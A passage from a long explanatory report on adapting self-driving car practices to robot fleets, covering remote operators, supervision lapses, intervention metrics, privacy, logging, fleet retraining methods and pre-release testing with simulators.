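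Helpers may also get late or incomplete information. Motional, another self-driving car company, told Markey's office that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from its vehicles to a helper. That delay matters less for a question about a blocked lane, because the car is still driving itself. But if an operator is moving a robot's hand at half a metre per second with the same delay, the hand is 15 centimetres from where the picture shows it. The operator may also be unable to feel the grip or see a carton hidden behind the robot's fingers. So a clumsy correction may be due more to the equipment than to the operator's judgement.

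Robot companies can copy how car companies check their helpers. Waymo told Markey that it reviews samples of its agents' work, and that an agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they complete more training. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. A robot company should also have two people independently label some of the same rollouts. If they disagree about one attempt in ten, a rise in the success rate from 97% to 98% is weak evidence that the robot has improved.

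### When the supervisor stops watching

A person can't correct a mistake without noticing it. In March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

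The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight and lack of safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Complacency tends to get worse as the machine improves. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

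Uber's data collection had also made supervision harder. Its cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and the other to note unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of safety. A robot company makes the same trade if it asks a supervisor to label failures while monitoring the robot.

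Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but managers seldom checked the video. They usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation, so Uber was, in effect, not reviewing a random sample. No colleague had reported this operator, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of the operator's earlier recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

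Robot supervisors may find it even harder to stay alert, especially if they watch several machines whose mistakes are rarely worse than a dropped carton. Lapses also spoil the data, because an attempt logged without an intervention may be a failure that the supervisor missed. A company can estimate how often this happens by occasionally inserting recorded failures into a remote supervisor's video feed. If supervisors catch eight out of ten, the true number of failures needing help is probably about a quarter higher than the log shows.

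### Measuring how much help a robot gets

Human help can make a robot look much more capable than it is to anyone who sees only the finished chores. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO, 1X's home robot, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025).

Company statistics can mislead in the same way. Suppose a shop robot makes 100 attempts in five hours and 98 succeed, but a person intervened in 30 of those successes. The company can truthfully advertise 98% success, though the robot succeeded without help in only 68% of attempts. If each intervention took two minutes, the robot needed 12 minutes of human work per hour. A buyer should ask for all three figures.

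Markey asked seven self-driving car companies how often helpers step in and how often their input changes the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to answer the first question. Waymo called the information a trade secret. It also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well they drive. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers that changed what a car did.

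Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. If every car were out, each could get on average at most 84 seconds of help an hour. Waymo's cars must therefore do nearly all of their own driving, although this doesn't show how often they would get stuck without help.

Published intervention rates may fall because the policy has improved, but also because the robot has easier tasks or its supervisors were told to wait longer before stepping in. Robot buyers should have their contracts require disclosure of these figures and the rules for stepping in, since car companies haven't volunteered them.

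### Recording homes and workplaces

1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025. Its chief executive said the company would ask early buyers to agree to let human operators look into their homes so that it could collect training data, according to The Jerusalem Post. Owners can use an app to choose when an operator may take control and which tasks the robot will do. They can also set no-go zones and have the system blur people. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes what appears to be a 1X statement that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. It isn't clear how that fits with asking buyers to agree in advance, so buyers should find out whether they can refuse the training use, the remote operators, or both.

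The data that Figure's humanoids collect in a factory can include recordings of people doing their jobs. An employer may agree to the recording, but its workers may not feel free to refuse. The contract should specify whether managers can use the footage to judge how fast people work.

Car companies also film people without asking them. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, which covers test cars that collect camera data, says the company doesn't link the recordings to other data that would let it identify people, and that the vehicles can't perform facial recognition. These protections make sense on a street, where a passer-by may be in view for a few seconds, but they aren't enough in a home, where a robot can film the same family for months and build up a detailed record of how they live, even with names and faces removed.

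Privacy measures can make a robot less safe. Blurring images may stop an operator from seeing that a child's fingers are close to the gripper, so the robot's onboard person detector should use the unblurred images. Letting families opt out of data collection can also bias the training data. If families with small children opt out more often, the policy will learn mostly from homes without small children.

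The car companies' approach to consent therefore doesn't carry over to homes. A robot company should ask for separate consent to remote operators, safety records and the use of images for training, and customers should be able to refuse the last and still keep the robot. The company can keep a useful safety record without images by logging forces and distances.

### A minimum log for each attempt

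Every attempt needs at least the following record, including the attempts that seem to go well.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters | Does it carry over from cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact policy, person detector and safety controller | Links a fault to the release that introduced it | Unchanged |
| Sensor window | Images and joint readings from well before the failure until after any recovery, and the chance of keeping the recording | A bad grasp may come half a minute before the drop | With changes, because causes may lie further back |
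| Forces | Commanded and measured forces at the joints and gripper | Shows whether the policy asked for too much force or the hardware delivered more than it asked for | With changes, because contact is a normal part of the work |
| People nearby | How many, how close, and whether any were children, but not who they were | Reveals close calls and gives a measure of exposure | With changes, because people may be within reach |
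| Interventions | Start, end, reason, and what the helper could see | Separates the robot's work from the person's and helps reviewers find bad corrections | Unchanged |
| Outcome | Success, failure or unknown, and who or what decided | Stops unwatched attempts from counting as successes | With changes, because each task needs its own definition of success |
| Harm or near miss | Any injury, damage or close call, separate from the outcome | A robot can shelve the milk and still hit a customer | With changes, because minor contact needs its own scale |

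The recorded model version is only useful if the robot runs that version throughout the attempt. AgiBot's *SOP* system can deliver a new model to its robots within seconds, but the robots switch at safe points, such as between attempts, so a change halfway through doesn't corrupt the record.

Most of these fields take up very little space. A robot with 14 joints that logs a commanded and a measured value for each joint 100 times a second, at four bytes per value, produces about 40 megabytes an hour. Three cameras, each recording at 5 megabits per second, together produce nearly 7 gigabytes an hour. A company can therefore keep the numbers for every attempt, and save images only for triggered events and the random sample, where the customer has agreed. When it saves images, it should keep the whole sequence. Yun points out that a single failed attempt can show the situation before the mistake,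 the bad action, the takeover and the recovery, all of which are lost if the company keeps only a "failed" label.

Some harm is discovered only later. A carton that the robot squeezed too hard may not leak until a customer gets it home. Staff need to be able to add late discoveries like this to the log without overwriting the original entry, which investigators may want to see.

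## Retraining on the fleet's own experience

The simplest way for a robot company to turn its recordings and corrections into a better policy is imitation learning, which trains the policy to copy good demonstrations. But a policy trained only this way has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, such as tipping a carton.

### Why small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared two ways of training such a policy. Suppose a task takes $T$ decisions, and the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each one while it stays in familiar situations. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at decision $t$ also spoils the remaining $T-t$ decisions. The expected number of bad decisions is then about

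$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2.$$

In their alternative, DAgger, engineers run the policy, have an expert supply the right action for each situation it reached, add these examples to the training data, and repeat the process. If the policy then errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations it causes, the expected number of bad decisions grows only with $\varepsilon T$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 100$, leaving constants aside, the bounds are 1 bad decision per attempt for plain copying and 0.01 for DAgger. Ross and colleagues tried the method on a car in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

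Robot tasks can be longer than that. AgiBot's policies plan about one second of movement at a time, so a three-minute task like making tea takes about 180 decisions. At the same error rate, the bounds become 3.24 and 0.018.

One of the constants in DAgger's bound matters for safety, though, because the bound is only useful if the expert could easily recover from a single wrong action. An operator can stand a carton back up after the robot knocks it over, but can't undo the burn after the robot pours hot tea over someone's hand.

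Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that 30 million examples were not enough for a Waymo driving policy to handle complex situations by imitation. They altered the recorded driving to create artificial collisions and departures from the road, and added training penalties for such events. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (December 2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. This cut failures in the most challenging test scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone, which already did well in the easy scenarios that the demonstrations covered. The later projects Gen-Drive (2024), CarPlanner (2025) and AlphaDrive (2025), cited in *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), also use reinforcement learning.

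### Sixteen robots, four hours

AgiBot's Learning While Deploying, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, applies reinforcement learning to a fleet of real robots. They started with 652.5 hours of recordings. Just over half were successful demonstrations, 128 hours were attempts by earlier policies, and in the remaining 188 hours people deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of the recorded hours showed failures, which plain imitation learning can't use.

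They first trained a policy on these recordings and then put it on 16 two-armed robots. Four robots restocked groceries, which made up four of the trial's eight tasks. The other twelve brewed tea, made juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. The fleet then learned as follows:

1. Each robot carries out a second of movement, looks again and plans the next second. A person takes over if they think the attempt needs correcting.
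2. The attempt's success label, 1 or 0, serves as the reward. Running out of time counts as failure.
3. The robot uploads the whole attempt, which typically becomes available for training 41 seconds later.
4. A central computer trains on roughly equal amounts of old and new data. It updates a critic, a model that estimates how valuable each action is for eventually succeeding, and uses the critic to adjust the policy.
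5. After every 50 training steps, the computer sends the new policy to all 16 robots. It typically arrives 38 seconds later.

The critic is needed because the reward comes only at the end, several minutes after the grasp that decided the outcome. It learns by passing value backwards, one second at a time:

$$Q(s_t, A_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma^{H} V(s_{t+H}).$$

Here $Q$ is the value of taking the chunk of actions $A_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $r_t$ is the reward earned during the chunk. $V$ is an optimistic estimate of the value of the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts this value once for each of the chunk's $H$ steps. If a firm grip usually leads to situations from which the robot succeeds, the grip gets a high value even though it earned no reward itself.

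The policy then shifts towards high-value actions, but the method ties it to the original imitation policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(A \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,A)/\lambda}.$$

Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2. Taken at face value, the formula then lets an action with a value of 1 gain at most about 1.65 times as much weight as an action with a value of 0. The robot can make many such choices during one attempt, so their effects add up.

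The four-hour run produced about 60 robot-hours of data. Afterwards the policy averaged 0.95 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for supervised fine-tuning, which only copies demonstrations. Most of the gain came from the four long tasks, where the average rose from 0.68 to 0.91.

Evaluators scored each stage of a long task, giving full marks for a clean success and half marks for a small flaw or a single retry, so the 0.91 doesn't mean that the robots completed 91% of the tasks. If a task had six stages and each went perfectly 91% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete the whole task without a flaw only 57% of the time.

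### Ninety-six robots copying their own successes

Learning While Deploying has people take over when a robot goes wrong, and a company may not be able to hire operators as fast as it builds robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues tried to do without new human corrections. Their method, Collective Experience Learning, ran on up to 96 AgiBot robots. People still trained the starting policy, labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and reset the table.

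The policy copies only successful attempts, but failures affect which ones it practises most. When a robot can't get the lid onto a phone box, for example, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending just before the attempt did, and searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions. It picks the ten closest matches and adds a second of movement before and after each. The training computer then samples these stretches more often, and their extra priority fades as new failures come in.

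Yu and colleagues tested the trained policies on two robots that had supplied no training data. With 96 robots learning, success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, so failures fell from 25 to 2 in 120 trials. Across five tasks, the policies trained with the largest fleets succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials.

Physical Intelligence calls its method of learning from corrections and rated actions RECAP. In *π\*0.6* (2025), the software labels each action "good" or "bad" depending on whether it turned out better than a value model predicted. The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and always receives the "good" label when the robot is working. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

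In the main trial of AgiBot's *SOP* system, ten robots learned for three hours using a version of DAgger based on human takeovers. They reached success rates of 94% in grocery restocking, 96% in laundry folding and 98% in box assembly. The system did less well with RECAP, another learning method, especially in the grocery tasks.

The three AgiBot trials made different choices about how often to update and how much old data to keep. (The training steps aren't directly comparable, because each trial's steps process different amounts of data.)

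| Trial | Largest fleet | New policy sent after | Old data used in updates | Term for harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOP* | 10 robots | 25 training steps | At least 20% | None |
| Learning While Deploying (Wang and colleagues) | 16 robots | 50 training steps | About half | None |
| Collective Experience Learning (Yu and colleagues) | 96 robots | 500 training steps | No original demonstrations or corrections | None |

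### What the training leaves out

Both of the larger trials trained robots only for task success. Wang and colleagues rewarded only success, and they list the lack of an explicit model of safety as one of their method's limitations. Yu and colleagues maximised $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[y(\tau)]$, where $y(\tau)$ is 1 if attempt $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Neither appendix describes a term, filter or label for harm to people.

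The appendix by Yu and colleagues defines failure in detail. A robot arranging flowers fails if it moves the vase by more than two centimetres, and a robot assembling a stool fails if it pokes the table. None of the rules covers a robot poking its operator. People monitored the robots' safety during the 96-robot run, but the training method had no label for their safety observations.

Some of the scoring rules could discourage caution. In the phone-packaging tests, a robot failed if it made no progress for more than eight seconds. A robot that waited ten seconds for someone to take their hand out of the box would have failed. If operators used this rule to label training attempts, the policy would never be trained to copy an attempt that included such a wait.

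Human rescues cause a different problem in Learning While Deploying. Suppose the robot swings towards a customer, and an operator takes over and finishes stocking the shelf. The attempt gets a reward of 1, like any other success. Because the critic passes value back to earlier actions, the dangerous swing can get some of the credit for the operator's rescue.

Filters meant to improve data quality can also remove evidence of danger. When Yu and colleagues trained their starting policy on human takeovers, they dropped the beginning of each takeover to avoid hesitant or abrupt movements. They also ignored the examples in each batch that the policy fit worst. Both choices make sense for learning to pack a phone, but either filter could remove an operator's sudden pull away from somebody's fingers. In the later fleet stage, their system discarded any attempt interrupted by a robot fault, such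 as a triggered joint limit. A movement that pushed a joint too far could therefore disappear from the data instead of counting as a failure.

### How a reward for speed can favour contact

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so faster success is worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success after 80 steps is worth $0.99^{80} = 0.45$, and a success after 100 steps is worth $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. Suppose the 80-step movement passes close to a bystander and sometimes brushes their arm, while the 100-step movement goes around them. Training will favour the faster movement because the reward doesn't penalise brushing the bystander.

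A penalty can reverse this, but it may have to be surprisingly large. The two movements differ in value by about 0.08. If the faster one brushes someone in one attempt out of 20, each contact has to cost more than 1.6, which is more than the reward for finishing the job. If it happens once in 1,000 attempts, each contact has to cost more than 80. (These figures leave out the discount on the penalty itself.)

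Wang and colleagues used a much weaker discount of 0.9999 per step, with 30 steps a second. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, their policy shortened the average attempt at the long tasks by 23.75 seconds. Under their discount, a success that much sooner is worth about 7% more. They suggest the robots were faster because they hesitated and retried less. Hesitating less is good at an empty table, but near people a hesitation may give someone time to move their hand away.

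Other objectives penalise time more directly. In the version of RECAP that Yu and colleagues built for comparison, the robot lost a point for every video frame until the attempt ended. Their own method had no time discount or penalty, but it can still favour a fast, careless movement if that movement succeeds more often.

### The policy chooses its next training data

A robot running a retrained policy produces the next batch of training data, so any behavior that helps it succeed will appear more often in that batch. Suppose a robot has two ways to reach past a customer and starts by using each half the time. The slow way succeeds in 90% of attempts and the fast way in 95%. If the company retrains on successes alone, the ratio of fast to slow attempts grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 in each round. The fast way makes up 75% of attempts after 20 rounds and 94% after 50. If the fast way also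 brushes people more often, contacts will increase while the success rate improves. Examples of the slow way will also become scarce, which makes that behavior harder to bring back.

Yu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a small update towards the policy's own successes raises its success rate. But this does not protect against a harmful habit that also helps the robot succeed. The EU's AI Act has a rule about feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning, although the rule mainly concerns biased outputs.

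The three AgiBot trials measured task performance, not whether a loop like this increases harm. With 16 robots, copying the fleet's own successes without searching for ones that matched its failures lowered phone-packaging success from 79.2% to 64.2%. Even the full method made the policy worse when the fleet was small, and success fell to 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets had too few varied successes to cover the situations where the policy failed. A company with eight robots therefore can't assume it will get the gains that 96 robots produced.

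Large fleets can have lopsided data too. In the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most attempts and others failed in most. If one robot succeeds 90% of the time and another 30%, and they make equally many attempts, the first supplies three quarters of the examples to copy. The policy then learns mostly from the place where it already works. Searching for successes that match failures helps correct this, but if no robot in the fleet has recorded a safe way around a child, the search can't find one.

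Learning While Deploying avoids part of the problem by learning directly from failures. Its critic's uncertainty also fell during training, which allowed the method to use more optimistic estimates. That makes sense if the robots have tried the alternatives, but uncertainty can also fall because they have stopped trying them, and a lower score doesn't show which has happened.

### How retraining can erase safe behaviour

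Retraining can damage useful behaviour even when the new data don't contradict it, because the policy stores its old and new skills in the same parameters. Suppose a robot learned from its original demonstrations to slow down near people, and the company then retrains it on a month of night shifts in empty shops. If the training data no longer include any people, nothing counteracts changes that weaken this habit. The robot could lose it while getting better at stocking shelves.

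Yu and colleagues found that a policy can lose most of its skill at a task when retrained on narrow data. They retrained a policy on human corrections from only one robot, then tested it on two others. Its success rate fell from 63.3% to 1.7% at assembling a stool and from 15.8% to 0.8% at a phone-charging task. They think the policy may have fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's way of working.

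People would quickly notice if a robot could no longer assemble a stool, but they may not notice if it stopped slowing down near people, because its success rate could stay the same or even rise. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compared the robots' behaviour around people before and after retraining, so their results can't rule out such a loss.

Collective Experience Learning seems especially exposed to it. The fleet stage didn't reuse the original demonstrations or corrections, and the store of successful attempts dropped old ones as new ones arrived. Each training process had room for roughly 100 phone-packaging attempts from four robots, which together completed about 60 attempts an hour. With a high success rate, the store would have turned over about every two hours, so by late afternoon the policy would no longer have been training on any attempts from the morning.

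*SOP* lists learning new skills without forgetting old ones as an open question. Kadam and Parsa note that attaching an untrained module for producing actions can also damage the existing knowledge of objects and language in the vision-language part of the model.

### Putting harm into the training

If a company logs harm separately from task success, it can exclude successes that involved harm from the examples its robots copy. This filter corrects the loop only when the harm is frequent. In the earlier example of reaching past a customer, suppose the fast way brushes someone in 10% of its successful attempts. Only 85.5% of fast attempts would then count as good examples, compared with 90% of slow ones, so the loop would begin to favour the slow way. But if the fast way brushes someone in only 1% of its successes, 94% of its attempts still count and the loop still favours it.

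For rare harm, engineers can set a limit instead of a penalty:

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le d,$$

where $C(\theta)$ is the rate of harmful contact and $d$ is the highest rate the company will accept. One way to train with this limit is to charge the policy for each contact and raise the charge for as long as the measured rate stays above $d$. Engineers then don't have to guess whether a contact should cost 1.6 or 80. They do have to measure the rate, and they can't wait for enough injuries to do that. They can use more frequent warning signs, such as grip force above a set level or fast movement close to a person. Even then, the policy may break the limit while it is still learning, so the robot also needs the fixed speed and force limits of an independent safety controller.

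Car research gives some support for training on harm directly. Bansal and colleagues penalised undesirable events, using their artificial collisions as examples, and found that this made their policy more robust. They also demonstrated the model on a real car. A robot company could similarly put padded dummy hands on the shelves of an empty test area and label any hard contact as harmful. The AgiBot trials provide no comparable evidence for robots because none trained on harm.

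The training software should also use the logged reason for each takeover. If an operator stepped in to protect someone, the software should treat the seconds before the takeover as a failure, even if the operator then completed the task. This would stop the critic from giving the robot credit for the operator's rescue.

Keeping old data in training can reduce the risk of forgetting. Han and colleagues mix new demonstrations with data from earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues keep old data in every stage of training, as does *SOP*. All three systems improved, but none of the papers includes a comparison without the old data, so its effect is uncertain.

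A random sample of old data may contain very little safety behaviour. Suppose one hour of AgiBot's 652.5 hours showed a robot slowing down for a person. If half the examples in each update came from these old recordings, only about one training example in 1,300 would show this. A company should keep such examples in a separate set and reserve a fixed share of every update, perhaps 5%, for them. It can also check whether the policy still reproduces the behaviour as training continues.

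Engineers can also freeze part of the model. During the live stage, Wang and colleagues froze the policy's vision-language part and trained only the part that produces actions. *SOP* froze the language part but kept training the vision and action parts. Kadam and Parsa describe knowledge insulation, a technique that prevents the action part's training signals from changing the vision-language part. These methods may help a robot to keep recognising a child, but they don't ensure that it keeps slowing down for one, because training still changes the part that chooses its movements.

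### The case for updating quickly

Slow updates are also a safety risk, because every robot keeps making a known mistake until the fix arrives. Suppose a fault makes robots drop a jar once in 200 attempts. A fleet of 96 robots, each making 15 attempts an hour, would drop about seven jars an hour. If the fix took four working hours, the fleet would drop about 29 jars before it arrived, compared with 576 if the fix took 80 hours.

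Fresh data can also improve a policy much more than additional demonstrations. In one comparison in *SOP*, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from about 58% to 61%, while a three-hour live run from a similar starting point raised it from 57% to 80%. The corrections helped because they addressed the current policy's mistakes, such as repeatedly failing to grip a piece of laundry. In a grocery trial, the policy reached 80% success after 72 minutes with four robots contributing data, and after 174 minutes with one.

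But more frequent updates don't always work better. Yu and colleagues tested three update intervals with 16 robots. The robots succeeded in 86.7% of trials when they received a new policy every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so chance may explain part of the gap. The researchers suggest that when updates are very frequent, the robots collect too little experience under each version.

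The argument for speed is also weaker for dangerous faults than for dropped jars, because the company should respond to a dangerous fault by switching off the task at once. The company can retrain the policy all day on a central computer and release only the versions that pass its tests. This loses some of the benefit of learning quickly, because the robots spend longer producing data with an older policy, but it stops the newest mistake from reaching every robot within a minute.

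### Which retraining methods robots can copy

Robot companies can use the same basic method as self-driving car fleets to train on corrections of a machine's own mistakes. The mathematics is the same for a car drifting out of its lane and a gripper drifting away from a carton. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning also works for both.

Penalties for harm need more adaptation because robots touch things as a normal part of their work, so the penalty has to depend on what the robot touched and how hard. Simulators also handle contact less reliably, so robot companies will have to do more of their reinforcement learning on real machines than Waymo does, in places where people can't get within reach.

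Driverless cars offer no good precedent for updating a robot's policy while it works. The robot trials show that such updating can quickly improve task success under close supervision, but not that it is safe around the public. It is easiest to justify for a bolted-down arm in a fenced cell, where a bad update will mostly damage goods. A company with robots in homes should retrain them centrally, with harm labels and protected examples of safe behaviour, and keep each new policy off the robots until it has passed separate tests for success and harm.

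## Testing a retrained model before release

Retraining may stop a robot from tipping over cartons but cause it to start crushing yoghurt pots. To catch this before a customer does, the company has to test the new policy on far more than the mistakes that prompted the retraining. Car companies combine several kinds of testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads. Simulation can mean either replaying recordings or running closed-loop tests.

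The least expensive test is replay, in which engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new model and compare its output with the old model's. A computer can get through thousands of scenes overnight, so replay is a good way to catch a detector that no longer picks up traffic cones. Replay can't show where the new model would have driven the car, so engineers use closed-loop simulation for that. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles of driving. On a closed course, staff can push a dummy out from behind a parked van and test how the real brakes and tyres perform, though they can stage only so many events in a day. On public roads, with a trained operator at the wheel, the car encounters situations that nobody would have thought to stage, but a careful operator may take over before a mistake has any visible consequence.

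*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo reviews for each candidate release. For one, Waymo compares the car's ability to avoid collisions started by other road users against a benchmark, such as a model of an alert, unimpaired human driver. For another, it uses real and simulated collisions and near misses to predict crashes per million miles, and checks whether the new release does worse than earlier ones. Waymo also sets target rates for how often cars stop where they shouldn't.

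Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which matters because a team that has seen the results can usually choose targets to fit them. Staff in charge of each test method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can judge the procedure but not how strict it is. Waymo published these criteria a year before it released the closed-lane fix that failed, so a faulty model can evidently get through a careful review.

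### How recordings flatter a model

A driving model can produce plans that look right in every recorded frame and still drive the car off the road. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions in *LaWanle*. One benchmark they used was NAVSIM, a popular test that gives a model one recorded moment and scores its plan for the next four seconds. Four of the models produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. When the same four drove whole turns in photorealistic closed-loop simulators, they completed only 9% to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient.

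Harder turns don't explain the gap. The simulators used different turns from NAVSIM, but the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of them. Gao and colleagues also ruled out flaws in the simulated images. The problem didn't show up in tests on the recordings because a human driver had steered the car into every position the models planned from. From these positions, one model's plans left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in only 2% to 3% of frames inside a junction. When the model planned from positions it had driven to itself, the figure was 12%. Small errors of angle were enough to spoil a turn. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction, in the direction each model handled worse, made three models fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed.

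Some scores computed on recordings predict closed-loop driving better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for the same models on recordings and in closed loop. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human's path didn't reliably predict closed-loop driving. NAVSIM's overall score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, predicted it much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. One very cautious model still fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. These results are compatible with the failed turns, because a score can rank models in roughly the right order without showing that all of them turn badly.

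Scores that compare a model's actions with recorded ones can also be too harsh. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they often penalise valid alternatives. For example, a robot that picks up a carton by its sides would lose marks if the demonstrator had gripped the top.

### Learned simulators and their realism

Closed-loop tests need a simulator, and car companies increasingly train one instead of building it by hand. This kind of simulator, called a world model, predicts what a machine's sensors will show next, given what the machine does. Waymo (2026) built its version on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and adapted it to produce camera images and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can send the car down a different route from the one it took, rearrange the traffic, or type a request for snow. Waymo's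 examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Being able to simulate floods doesn't ensure that engineers have tested the ones that cause trouble. Waymo published its examples in February and had to recall its cars over flooded lanes that spring.

Two critics doubt that companies can trust such simulators. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Koopman describes the arrangement as AI talking to AI and asks, "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, objects to using simulated data both to build a system and to validate it. Waymo told Axios that its internal benchmarks show its highest level of realism to date, but gave no figure.

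Waabi, another self-driving company, does give one. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes a paired test. Engineers record a real drive and rebuild it digitally, with the same vehicles, weather and road. The same software then drives the digital version in closed loop, and they compare the two paths:

$$\text{realism} = 100 \times (1 - \text{average relative distance between the paths}).$$

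Waabi's score was 99.7%. Urtasun argues that comparing overall statistics isn't enough, because a car could, for example, brake hard for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and just as often for scraps of tyre on the road.

Paired testing is a good answer to Koopman's question, but an average can hide dangerous errors. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, an error of 0.3% over 300 metres is 90 centimetres, which could be enough to make a car hit a cyclist instead of passing. The drives that Waabi shows are also fairly ordinary lane changes, merges and exits. Nobody has a real drive past a tornado to compare with the simulated one, so engineers can't use paired testing to check realism in the rare events for which they most need the simulator.

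The behaviour of simulated road users needs a separate check. In Waymo's public Sim Agents Challenge, entrants generate 32 possible futures for each scene. They score well if the road users' recorded behaviour is likely, judging by those simulated futures.

### Testing robots on real and simulated tables

Robot developers have a similar problem with easy benchmarks. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, is the benchmark they report most often for VLA models, and Kadam and Parsa list several models that score 97% or more on it. When researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, two models that had scored above 90% fell to 0%. In another set of tests, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

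Real trials avoid the simulator's errors but take time. AutoEval detects success and resets the scene automatically, so it can test a robot day and night, and its scores closely match those from trials run by people. RoboArena spreads the work across seven institutions that use the same type of robot. Evaluators compare two policies without knowing which is which, and the rankings from more than 600 such comparisons were more accurate than those from one central evaluation.

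The company should run some of these trials on machines that supplied no training data, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. A company with robots in shops should also exclude all of one shop's data from training and test the model there, because trials in a shop the model was trained on, even with a new robot, show little about how it will handle shelves it hasn't seen.

Google DeepMind has tested whether a learned simulator can replace some of this work. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted the company's video generator, Veo. The adapted model takes a picture of the scene and a series of planned arm positions, and generates video of what should happen next from four cameras at once. The researchers ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in this simulator and on real two-armed robots, with five tasks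 and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests in altered scenes.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. A company could therefore use it to choose between candidates, but not to predict how often the chosen version will fail. In the later tests, the researchers altered the simulated scenes by changing the background, adding soft toys as distractions or swapping in unfamiliar objects, then rebuilt these scenes on real tables. For the best policy, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these changes. The average ranking error was six percentage points, where the error for each condition is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any condition that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. This is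 encouraging, but it comes from very few conditions.

The researchers also used the simulator to look for unsafe behavior. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same things when the researchers staged these scenes with props. This may be the best use of such a simulator, because a false alarm leads only to a careful check on real hardware. But the confirmed examples don't show how many dangers the simulator missed, and each simulated attempt lasted only eight seconds, far too short for a task like making tea.

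Safety benchmarks for these models mostly test whether they recognise danger. ASIMOV, for example, draws on real scenes and hospital injury reports, and its second version adds video. Choromanski and colleagues point out that such benchmarks don't let the model act. They therefore have the same weakness as recorded driving scenes. A model may know that scissors can break a laptop screen and still close the lid on them.

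### Contact, friction and soft objects

A car simulator mostly has to get positions and speeds right, and a small error in the road's grip usually changes the braking distance a little. In a robot's hand, a similar error can change the result completely. Suppose two fingers each press on a carton with force $N$, and the friction coefficient is $\mu$. The carton stays put if

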